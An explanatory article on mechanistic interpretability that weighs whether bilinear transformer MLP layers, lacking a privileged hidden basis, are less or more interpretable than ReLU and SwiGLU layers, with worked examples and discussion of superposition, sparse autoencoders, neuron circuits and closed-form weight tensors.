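# Whether losing a privileged hidden basis makes bilinear layers less or more interpretable

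## What bilinear layers, gated layers and privileged bases are

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that multiplies two linear projections of its input element by element and applies no activation function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, disagree about what they gain or lose by removing the activation function. One view is that the layer's hidden units are then no longer natural units of analysis, so researchers who study networks neuron by neuron lose their object of study. The other view is that the layer is an exact quadratic function whose coefficients can be computed from its weights, and the choice of hidden coordinates no longer matters.

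### Four layers on one input

The layers in dispute are part of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer turns each token of text into a vector and passes it through alternating attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on one token at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds a linear projection of its result back in.

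An MLP layer projects its input up to a wider vector, typically four times the width of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear operation, and projects the result back down. Each coordinate of the wide vector is a hidden unit, or neuron. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of the network that skips them leaves most of it unexplained.

Below, x is the input, V and W are matrices that project it up, P is the matrix that projects back down, ⊙ is the element-wise product, and σ is a function that acts on each coordinate separately. The original transformer's MLP has one upward projection and computes P ReLU(Vx), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A gated linear unit (GLU) adds a second upward projection and uses one to scale the other, giving P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)). In the original GLU, σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Shazeer (2020), in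 *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried other choices, including Swish, z times sigmoid(βz), with β = 1, which gives SwiGLU. Removing σ gives the bilinear layer, P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). Shazeer traces this layer to Mnih and Hinton in 2007, and *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it as the simplest GLU variant.

Notation varies between papers. Shazeer applies σ to the W projection, while Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to V, as above. The choice makes no difference for a bilinear layer, since the product is the same in either order, but it matters for SwiGLU. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls V the gate projection, W the up projection and P the down projection. All these formulas omit bias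 terms, which one can restore by appending a constant 1 to the input.

To see how the layers differ, let x = (2, 1). Let V have rows (1, 0) and (1, −3), let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and let P add the two hidden units into a single output. Then Vx = (2, −1) and Wx = (3, 2).

| Layer | Formula | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | P ReLU(Vx) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| GLU | P((Wx) ⊙ sigmoid(Vx)) | (2.642, 0.538) | 3.180 |
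| SwiGLU | P((Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx)) | (5.285, −0.538) | 4.747 |
| Bilinear | P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | (6, −2) | 4 |

The second hidden unit is the one to watch. Its gate value is −1, which ReLU cuts to nothing and Swish shrinks to about −0.27, whereas the bilinear layer uses it at full strength. The bilinear layer also has a symmetry that the ReLU MLP lacks. Replace x by −x and its output is 4 again, because both factors change sign, while the ReLU MLP's output drops to 1. Double x and the bilinear output goes up fourfold, to 16. Multiplying out the two products gives the reason: for any input, the output is x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6x₂². (An array of such coefficients, one set for each output, is what researchers call the bilinear tensor.)

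A GLU has three matrices and the older MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to compare layers of equal size. The gated variants mostly performed better. SwiGLU has since become the usual choice in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it. The bilinear layer is still used mostly in research, so it matters whether conclusions about it also hold for SwiGLU.

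### Features, superposition and polysemantic units

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for what the numbers in a hidden vector represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion central yet elusive. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered several definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". If features had to be properties that people understand, the definition would exclude any that a network discovers before people do. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

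In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) use the word more loosely, to mean linear directions in activation space that appear interpretable. That usage suits a dispute about neurons better because it does not define the word in terms of neurons.

If features are directions, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these extra directions to represent more features is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because they are then seldom active together.

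Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon.

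A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Superposition makes units polysemantic, but units can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Neel Nanda points out in a glossary entry quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose a layer has two units and two features, and the features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each unit responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But the layer has as many dimensions as features, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own unit. No rotation could do that for five features in two dimensions. Choosing a different basis can therefore fix misalignment between features and units, but it can't remove superposition, and much of the disagreement over bilinear layers depends on which of these problems real networks have.

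### What makes a basis privileged

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "privileged basis" for transformers in 2021. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". They say that only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have privileged bases in a transformer. The residual stream does not, because rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

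*Toy Models of Superposition* gives a test for whether a basis is privileged. If you apply any invertible matrix M to a word embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model computes the same function in different coordinates, so there is no reason to study the original coordinates in particular. Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function breaks this symmetry. In their view, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee that they will. Without one, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable, and they typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

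The ReLU MLP from the table shows the symmetry breaking. Its hidden vector before the activation is (2, −1), and its output is ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. Now rotate that vector by 90 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), and try to undo the rotation after the activation:

- The rotated vector is (1, 2).
- ReLU leaves it as it is, since both entries are positive.
- Rotating back gives (2, −1), and the sum is 1 instead of 2.

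Changing the output matrix P cannot undo the effect of the rotation. For the input x = (0, −1/3), the vector before the activation is (0, 1), and the original layer outputs 1. The rotated vector is (−1, 0), so ReLU sets both units to zero, and the output is zero for every choice of P. Without the ReLU, the rotation and its inverse would cancel. Some changes that don't mix units still preserve the output of a ReLU layer. We can reorder the units or, as Elhage and colleagues note of their own toy model, multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

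The phrase "privileged basis" covers three different claims, and much of the argument over bilinear layers comes from sliding between them.

**The architectural claim** is that the layer's formula breaks rotation symmetry, so the neighbouring weights cannot absorb a rotation of the hidden vector. This can be checked algebraically before any training. A ReLU layer breaks the symmetry and a purely linear one does not. The answer for a bilinear layer is less obvious than it looks, because an element-wise product also acts on individual coordinates.

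**The functional claim** is that nobody can write down what the layer computes without referring to its hidden units. This is close to true for the ReLU MLP in the example. Its output, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂), has creases along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 3x₂, where the two units switch on, so the shape of the function reflects the individual units. The bilinear output, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6x₂², has no creases, and its formula doesn't refer to any hidden unit.

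Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, draws the contrast by calling feature construction in ReLU layers "non-decomposable". A ReLU can be thought of as multiplying each coordinate by 0 or 1, but one has to run the layer to learn which. The term is a little strong, since a ReLU layer is linear within each region of its input space, though the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of units. Pearce and colleagues complain in *Weight-based Decomposition* that a privileged neuron basis stops them from changing to a basis of features, and their complaint concerns this functional claim. Anyone who hopes to read individual neurons, however, needs a privileged basis.

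**The empirical claim** is that features in trained networks line up with the axes. This can be true even where the architectural claim is false. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 dimensions had extreme values, which would be unexpected if the coordinates were arbitrary. They also computed the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which should be 3 if every feature points in a random direction. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the activations.

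They ruled out layer normalisation and, with slightly less confidence, floating-point rounding. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time. Models that they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the alignment appears to be a side effect of training that the network does not need. They acknowledge that the evidence implicating Adam is circumstantial, but it is enough to show that trained features can align with particular axes even when the network's formula has no preferred ones.

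The empirical claim can also be false when the architectural one is true. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues gives good reasons to expect interpretable neurons in transformer MLPs, including the activation function, but reports that the neurons were much harder to interpret than those reasons suggest.

Evidence from image networks is mixed. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) started with a network that had 92% accuracy. They randomly rotated one layer's vector before the activation, froze that layer, retrained every layer after it, and then did the same to the next layer. Retraining could not compensate for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the axes matter. But when they trained networks from different random starts, the units did not converge on a common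 set, even in networks 32 times as wide as the base model.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of separately trained image networks agree more than chance would predict. The two findings are compatible, because axes can agree more than they would under random rotations and still be far from a one-to-one match. Neither study tested whether a person could say what the units respond to.

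### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Many researchers now interpret activations using directions learned from data rather than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model trained on a network's activations. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions (the dictionary) weighted by those numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many numbers active at once. If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, the dictionary can give each of the features that share neurons its own direction.

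A transcoder has the same parts, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again through a wide set of mostly inactive units. Researchers can then study the transcoder instead of the layer.

Neither tool requires the original hidden units to mean anything, so losing them is less of a problem. But both tools depend on data. Pearce and colleagues object in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionary methods describe which features are present but not how the weights form them or what effect they have downstream. A transcoder does explain how outputs arise from inputs, but the explanation describes the transcoder, which is not guaranteed to match the original layer on inputs unlike those in the training data.

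## The case that losing the hidden basis costs interpretability

A researcher who wants to know what a ReLU MLP layer contributes to a model's answer can start with the hidden units, since their basis is privileged. If the hidden coordinates of a bilinear layer are arbitrary, as this view assumes, she first has to decide which directions to study.

No published paper seems to make this case in full. Most of it follows from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 definition of a privileged basis, and people who favour bilinear layers have conceded parts of it.

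### Ready-made units

In a layer with 2,048 hidden units, a researcher can label each unit by looking at the inputs that produce its largest values. She can ablate a unit by replacing its value with zero or its average, then measure how the output changes. She can also follow a unit through training, because its index stays the same. Comparing separately trained models is harder, since their units need not match, but labeling, ablating and following units require only one model. The researcher also did not pick the units to suit her hypothesis.

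That last point matters because a researcher who can choose any direction can find a pattern that isn't there. Suppose the researcher labels each of 500 inputs "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. If the 500 hidden vectors are linearly independent, which is possible in 2,048 dimensions, then some direction has a positive dot product with every "yes" and a negative one with every "no". That direction looks like a perfect detector, even though the labels are random. The chance that any of the 2,048 fixed units matches the labels in this way is at most 1 in 2⁴⁸⁹. Testing on new inputs would expose the false detector, but researchers depend less on this check when they did not choose the candidate directions.

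Directions computed from the weights avoid this problem because computing them requires no labelled data, but the weights can still support more than one account of the same computation. Suppose a bilinear layer outputs x₁x₂. One hidden unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂ can produce this output, and so can two units that each square their input, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². For x = (3, 1), the first version gives 3 and the second gives 4 − 1. A researcher could describe the layer as one unit that detects two things occurring together, or as one unit that responds to the total and another that subtracts the mismatch. Both descriptions are exact on every input, so she cannot choose between them by testing inputs and outputs.

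Sharkey, who proposed bilinear layers as an aid to interpretability, treats one projection as supplying default output directions and the other as modifying them. He acknowledges that the choice of these directions "will always be somewhat arbitrary", because linear transformations do not imply a privileged basis. His candidates include the singular vectors of the weights, the singular vectors of the activations, and directions that are as statistically independent as possible over the data. These will generally differ, and he leaves it to experiments to show whether any works.

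Pearce and colleagues concede something similar in the limitations of *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method needs a meaningful output direction to start. In a shallow model they can use the directions for the possible answers, but in deeper models they take directions from sparse autoencoders.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that explanations built on a learned dictionary may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose, as well as the model's own mechanisms. This concern applies to any architecture, but it is more serious for a model whose own units give researchers nothing to compare the dictionary with.

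### Signs and thresholds

Another argument is that individual bilinear units would be harder to interpret than ReLU units even if hidden units were the right things to look at. A ReLU unit computes ReLU(v·x), where v is its row of the matrix V, and is off below a threshold. A bilinear unit computes (w·x)(v·x), which has no such threshold and is positive whenever its two factors are both positive or both negative.

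The table gives the output of three kinds of unit for each combination of signs.

| v·x | w·x | ReLU unit | SwiGLU unit | Bilinear unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.52 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −3.52 | −4 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.48 | −4 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.48 | 4 |

Suppose w·x is positive for French text and negative for English, and v·x is positive for questions and negative for statements. The ReLU unit responds to questions. The SwiGLU unit responds positively to French questions, negatively to English questions, and only weakly to statements. The bilinear unit gives the same positive value for French questions and English statements. Someone who looked only at the French examples would mislabel the bilinear unit.

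The SwiGLU unit separates these two cases better as the gate value grows. Reversing both signs divides its output by e^|v·x|, because sigmoid(z)/sigmoid(−z) = eᶻ. The factor is 7.4 when the gate value is 2 and 148 when it is 5, whereas for a bilinear unit it is always 1.

Adding a bias does not give the bilinear unit an off state either. A ReLU unit with a bias of −2 outputs zero until v·x exceeds 2, so if v·x follows a standard normal distribution, the unit is off for about 98% of inputs. With the same bias in both factors, a bilinear unit computes (w·x − 2)(v·x − 2). Its output is 1 when both projections are 3 and 4 when both are 0, so it can respond more strongly to an input with no component in either direction than to one with a large component in both.

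An explanation of a ReLU layer's output can leave out every unit that is at zero, which saves the researcher work. A bilinear unit is exactly zero only if one of its factors is zero, so on almost every input every unit contributes something, and the researcher has to decide how small a contribution to ignore. Multiplying two small factors helps a little because the product is smaller than either one (two factors of 0.1 give 0.01), but the researcher still has to choose a cut-off.

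In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) give an idea of what a gate contributes. They studied 12 language models, ten with SwiGLU and two with GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar function called GELU. In most neurons, the two input vectors, w and v, were close to perpendicular. Yet in several neurons they examined closely, both vectors seemed to test for the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

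Their explanation is geometric. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with each. A neuron whose input vectors are both (1, 0) responds positively wherever x₁ > 0, which is half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it responds strongly and positively only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive, so it picks out the concept more precisely. A bilinear unit with those two vectors computes x₁x₂, which is just as positive where both coordinates are negative. Double checking still narrows its positive region, but only from nearly the whole plane to half of it.

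How much the opposite quarter matters depends on how often inputs land there. If "minus a concept" rarely occurs, the ambiguity is harmless. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose output concerns the word "again", and whose strongest negative activations come in contexts with no obvious connection to that word. They suspect that superposition sometimes pushes the residual stream towards "minus again" by accident. If so, the same accidents would affect a bilinear layer, which has no gate to damp them.

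Still, the argument from signs is weaker than it first appears, because the neurons of current models do not behave like ReLU units either. When the gate is open, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation depends on its other factor, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. One neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined promotes the word "when" through negative activations. The small negative values of Swish can also matter. In the "again" neuron, they reinforce the word where it is already a plausible continuation. A researcher can also inspect the two factors of a bilinear unit separately, though this takes more work because the unit needs four labels where a ReLU unit needs one.

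The sign problem also affects units that researchers compute from the weights. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues report that the positive and negative sides of a single eigenvector can represent handwritten 1s with different slopes.

### What neurons are worth in practice

This argument assumes that ready-made units are worth having, which many researchers have doubted. The usual reason, given in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), is that interpretable features, such as those found by SAEs, are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. If every feature involves thousands of neurons, a circuit made of neurons will be too large to read.

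Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this belief on Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They worked as follows:

- They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four versions of the task to estimate how much each unit affects the choice of verb form.
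- They kept the units with the largest effects and replaced all the others with their average activations.
- On 40 new pairs, they measured whether the remaining circuit preserved the model's preference for the right verb, and whether removing the circuit destroyed it.

Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) scored almost perfectly on both measures and matched circuits built from SAE features. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of hidden units were also much smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

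The hundredfold difference is the closest thing to a measure of how much interpretability is lost without a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units do better because the element-wise nonlinearity privileges their coordinates, while nothing privileges the coordinates of the output. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, partly because the hidden vector is wider than the output vector and so offers more candidates. More importantly, two element-wise operations act on the hidden units of a SwiGLU layer, the Swish function and the product, and a bilinear layer would keep the product. Arora and colleagues didn't test a bilinear model, so their result doesn't show which operation is responsible for the hidden units' advantage.

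One detail of their method even favours bilinear layers. To estimate effects, they hold the sigmoid factor inside Swish constant at its value for the given input, which makes the layer bilinear for that calculation. They then have to halve the gradient that passes through the product, because multiplying a quadratic function's gradient by its input gives twice its output. For the earlier bilinear example, x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6x₂², the gradient at x = (2, 1) is (7, −6) and its dot product with x is 8, while the output is 4. They measured the resulting circuits on the original model, with Swish intact. So the threshold may matter for how the neurons became useful during training, but researchers do not need it to trace effects through them.

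Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then scaled the activations of each group up or down. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

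These neurons already had descriptions from earlier work at Transluce, the organisation behind the study. Transluce had a language model propose 20 descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. Building such a catalogue seems to require a fixed list of units. Positive and negative activations needed separate descriptions. One neuron in layer 30, for example, responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Splitting by sign works for SwiGLU neurons because a strong activation of either sign requires an open gate. For a bilinear unit, each sign would still mix two cases, because flipping the signs of both factors leaves their product unchanged.

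A fixed list of neurons does not remove the researcher's discretion either. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand and left out 12 others that were active on every dataset. They acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even a circuit with few neurons may include some that are hard to interpret.

A fixed list of neurons also makes it possible to survey all of them. Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights to compare the direction each neuron writes with the two directions it reads. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction they read (cosine similarity above 0.5 in absolute value), and the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. In all 12 models, the median similarity between the output vector and w is positive in the earlier layers and negative at the end. Such statistics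 allow models to be compared even if no neuron in one has a counterpart in another. Their interpretations of individual neurons are weaker evidence, because they deliberately chose neurons they expected to be interpretable.

Gao and colleagues obtained more readable neurons by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero during training. They used GPT-2-style transformers with a GELU activation and no gate. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss.

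One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer produce two signals, one that marks an opening quotation mark of either kind and one that distinguishes double from single. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the matching closing mark. But such models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

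*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Dense models have neurons too, so a privileged basis is not enough to make a network interpretable. A network may also have a privileged basis without an activation function. Sparse weights favour particular axes by themselves, since rotating the coordinates would fill in the zeros. In Gao and colleagues' models, even coordinates of the residual stream often correspond to recognisable concepts. Sparsity would presumably give a bilinear layer preferred axes too.

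Small circuits are also imperfect evidence. A LessWrong replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the extraction procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model was supposed to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

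In another test, the replication extracted circuits using only sentences in which two people had different genders. When the two people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.81. Many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero, so although they were small and readable, they did not capture what the model was doing.

A commenter on the post suspects that recent work on neurons has the same flaw, but has not checked. The flaw probably affects Arora and colleagues' work less, because they rank neurons by estimated effect. Gao and colleagues search directly for a small set that gives a low loss, which can more easily find sets of deletions that happen to cancel out. The Dallas experiment also scaled neurons inside the whole model, so it does not depend on deleting everything else.

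### The reply from circuit tracing

Defenders of bilinear layers can answer that many researchers have already stopped using neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, which supplied the Dallas question, traced effects between features from cross-layer transcoders, a variant of the transcoder, instead of between neurons. They report that it found the same six groups in a different model. If researchers replace ready-made units even when a model has them, a model without them can't be much harder to interpret. The replacement tools also work on bilinear models. Pearce and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs on several bilinear transformers.

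The reply defeats the strong claim that a researcher without a privileged hidden basis has nothing to label or ablate, since she can use dictionary features instead. But an SAE traditionally passes each feature through a ReLU, which gives it a threshold and an off state. Researchers who gave up on neurons built new units with the properties that a bilinear unit lacks. The popularity of dictionaries is evidence against relying on a model's own neurons, but it does not show that researchers can do without a list of units that switch off.

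Arora and colleagues also point out that dictionaries leave part of the original activations unexplained, that their features can split or absorb one another, and that applying them throughout a model's training takes extra computation. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are parts of the model. They also provide a baseline for judging learned features. According to Arora and colleagues, Anthropic's methods paper compared its transcoders only with neurons selected by activation size, not with neurons ranked by the same gradient method as the transcoder features. It is therefore unclear how much of the success of circuit tracing comes from the learned features and how much from the tracing.

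In a comparison on the agreement task, the neurons of a SwiGLU model did about as well as SAE features. The task is simple and its sentences follow templates, so the result may not extend to messier behaviour. If it does, giving up neurons means losing units that work about as well as SAE features and are available without training an SAE.

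## The case that closed-form weights make the hidden basis irrelevant

A privileged neuron basis helps only people who want to work with neurons. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues want to work with features, and they count the privileged basis as one of two major obstacles to understanding MLP layers. They say it prevents a change to a feature basis and makes linear combinations of neurons hard to handle. The other obstacle is that activation functions make input features interact in groups of every size.

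In a ReLU layer, the sum of two neurons is ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x). This generally can't be written as a single ReLU neuron, so a researcher who cares about the sum has to describe both neurons. In a bilinear layer, each neuron is a table of coefficients, and the sum of two neurons is the sum of their tables. Researchers can also study such a table without running the layer, an advantage over ReLUs that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) stress in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a short web summary of their work.

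This view requires only that researchers can give a complete account of the layer without mentioning its hidden coordinates, whether or not those coordinates are arbitrary.

### The precedent from attention

Researchers already analyse attention layers in this way. An attention head scores how much a token x should draw on a token y by taking the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, which equals xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. The score depends on the two matrices only through their product W_QᵀW_K, and applying the same rotation to all queries and keys leaves every score unchanged. Queries and keys therefore have no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues study this product instead, along with a second product that describes what the head writes once it has attended to a token.

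"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes each attention head with two matrix products, one for where the head looks and one for what it writes, and loses little by ignoring the coordinates inside the head. Multiplying these products by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives tables of how tokens affect one another. The tables also exposed mistakes the model makes. Because a head stores where to look and what to write separately, one that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The eigenvalues of the second product suggested that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying tokens.

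Elhage and colleagues could not do the same for MLP layers, because the activation function between the matrices prevents multiplying them together. They expected researchers would have to interpret neurons in those layers. Sharkey proposed bilinear layers as a way around this problem. He wrote a one-layer transformer, including its attention and MLP, as a sum of terms that each correspond to a path from the input tokens to the output.

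The parallel with attention is imperfect. Applying the same rotation to queries and keys leaves their dot products unchanged, but a bilinear layer multiplies its hidden coordinates one at a time, so rotating them may change the output. In both cases, however, the intermediate coordinates do not appear in the final formula.

### From three weight matrices to one table

A toy layer with two inputs shows how the hidden units drop out. Let x₁ be 1 if a phrase contains a negating word such as "not" and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 for a favourable word, −1 for an unfavourable one, and 0 if the phrase has neither. The layer has a single output, 4x₁x₂, which later layers could use as support for a negative continuation. The output is 4 for "not good", −4 for "not bad", and 0 for "good" or "not" alone.

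Either one or two hidden units can compute this function, as with x₁x₂ earlier. Layer A has one hidden unit, with w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and an output weight of 4. Layer B has two hidden units that each square a weighted sum of the inputs: one has w = v = (1, 1) and output weight 1, and the other has w = v = (1, −1) and output weight −1. Sharkey sketched a method that Pearce and colleagues developed in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method treats the two layers as follows.

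1. Write each hidden unit as a matrix. The unit computes (w·x)(v·x), which equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The entry of wvᵀ in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. For layer A the matrix is [[0, 1], [0, 0]].
2. Stack these matrices into a three-way array, with entry wₐᵢvₐⱼ for hidden unit a and inputs i and j. This is the bilinear tensor in its first form.
3. Fold in the output matrix P. For output k, add up the units' matrices with weights pₖₐ, which gives Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₖₐwₐᵢvₐⱼ. The index a has been summed away, so only inputs and outputs remain. Layer A gives [[0, 4], [0, 0]], and layer B gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]] − [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] = [[0, 2], [2, 0]].
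4. Replace each output's matrix by the average of itself and its transpose. Layer A's matrix becomes [[0, 2], [2, 0]], the same as layer B's.
5. Choose an output direction u and add up the outputs' matrices with weights uₖ. The result is the interaction matrix Q, and xᵀQx is the layer's output along u. With a single output there is nothing to choose, so Q = [[0, 2], [2, 0]].

Step 4 doesn't change the layer's output. Averaging discards only the antisymmetric part of the matrix, a matrix K with Kᵀ = −K. Since xᵀKx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀKᵀx, which is −xᵀKx, so it must be zero. In layer A, the discarded part is [[0, 2], [−2, 0]], which contributes 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₁ = 0.

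The direction u in step 5 can be any direction a researcher cares about, such as the one for a particular next word or the difference between the directions for two words. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs*, a later paper, also forms a weighted sum of one-unit matrices for a chosen output direction. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a GLU without its activation function as exactly equivalent to a three-way tensor of weights.

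The full tensor is bigger than the weights it comes from. In one of the small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, the residual stream has 512 dimensions and each MLP layer has 2,048 hidden units. A layer's three matrices hold about 3.1 million weights, while the tensor has 512³ entries, about 134 million. But nobody has to build the tensor. For a given u, weighting the hidden units by Pᵀu gives Q directly, and Q has only 262,144 entries. Elhage and colleagues similarly say of attention that running a model in its multiplied-out form would be horribly inefficient, but that the form is easier to understand.

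The closed form can also include biases. With biases b and c, a hidden unit computes (w·x + b)(v·x + c), which expands into the old product, a linear term and a constant. The linear term lets an input have an effect by itself. In the toy layer, changing the hidden unit to (x₁ − ½)x₂ makes the output 4x₁x₂ − 2x₂, so "good" alone gives −2 and "not good" gives 2. The version without biases cannot express this reversal of sentiment. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that performance did not suffer, though they needed biases in one toy classification task that depends on a threshold.

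### Why the table identifies the function

Layers A and B had to end up with the same matrix, because we can recover a bias-free bilinear layer's matrix from its outputs alone, without knowing its weights. Let f(x) be the layer's output along some direction. An input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives the diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ. To get an off-diagonal entry Qᵢⱼ, we set inputs i and j to 1 together, subtract the output each gives alone, and halve the result. In the toy layer, f(1, 1) = 4 and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0, so Q₁₂ = ½(4 − 0 − 0) = 2.

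This way of recovering a symmetric tensor from a polynomial is called polarisation. It implies that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) extend the result to polynomials of any degree and use it to measure two networks' similarity from their weights.

With 512 input dimensions, Q has 131,328 independent entries, so measuring the layer's output along u on a suitable list of 131,328 test inputs determines that output for every possible input. This rules out unexpected behaviour along u on untested inputs. No finite list can do this for ReLU layers with biases, because a unit with a large enough negative bias can be inactive for every input on the list and still activate for others.

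Polarisation also gives a reply to the objection that the weights support several accounts of the same computation. Layers A and B are different rank decompositions of the same tensor, which means each expresses it as a sum of simple products, one per hidden unit. On this view, the tensor is what the layer computes, and the hidden units only reflect which decomposition training happened to produce. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that an element-wise product singles out particular internal coordinates, but they say this matters only when analysing the pieces of a network separately, not for anything computed from the whole tensor.

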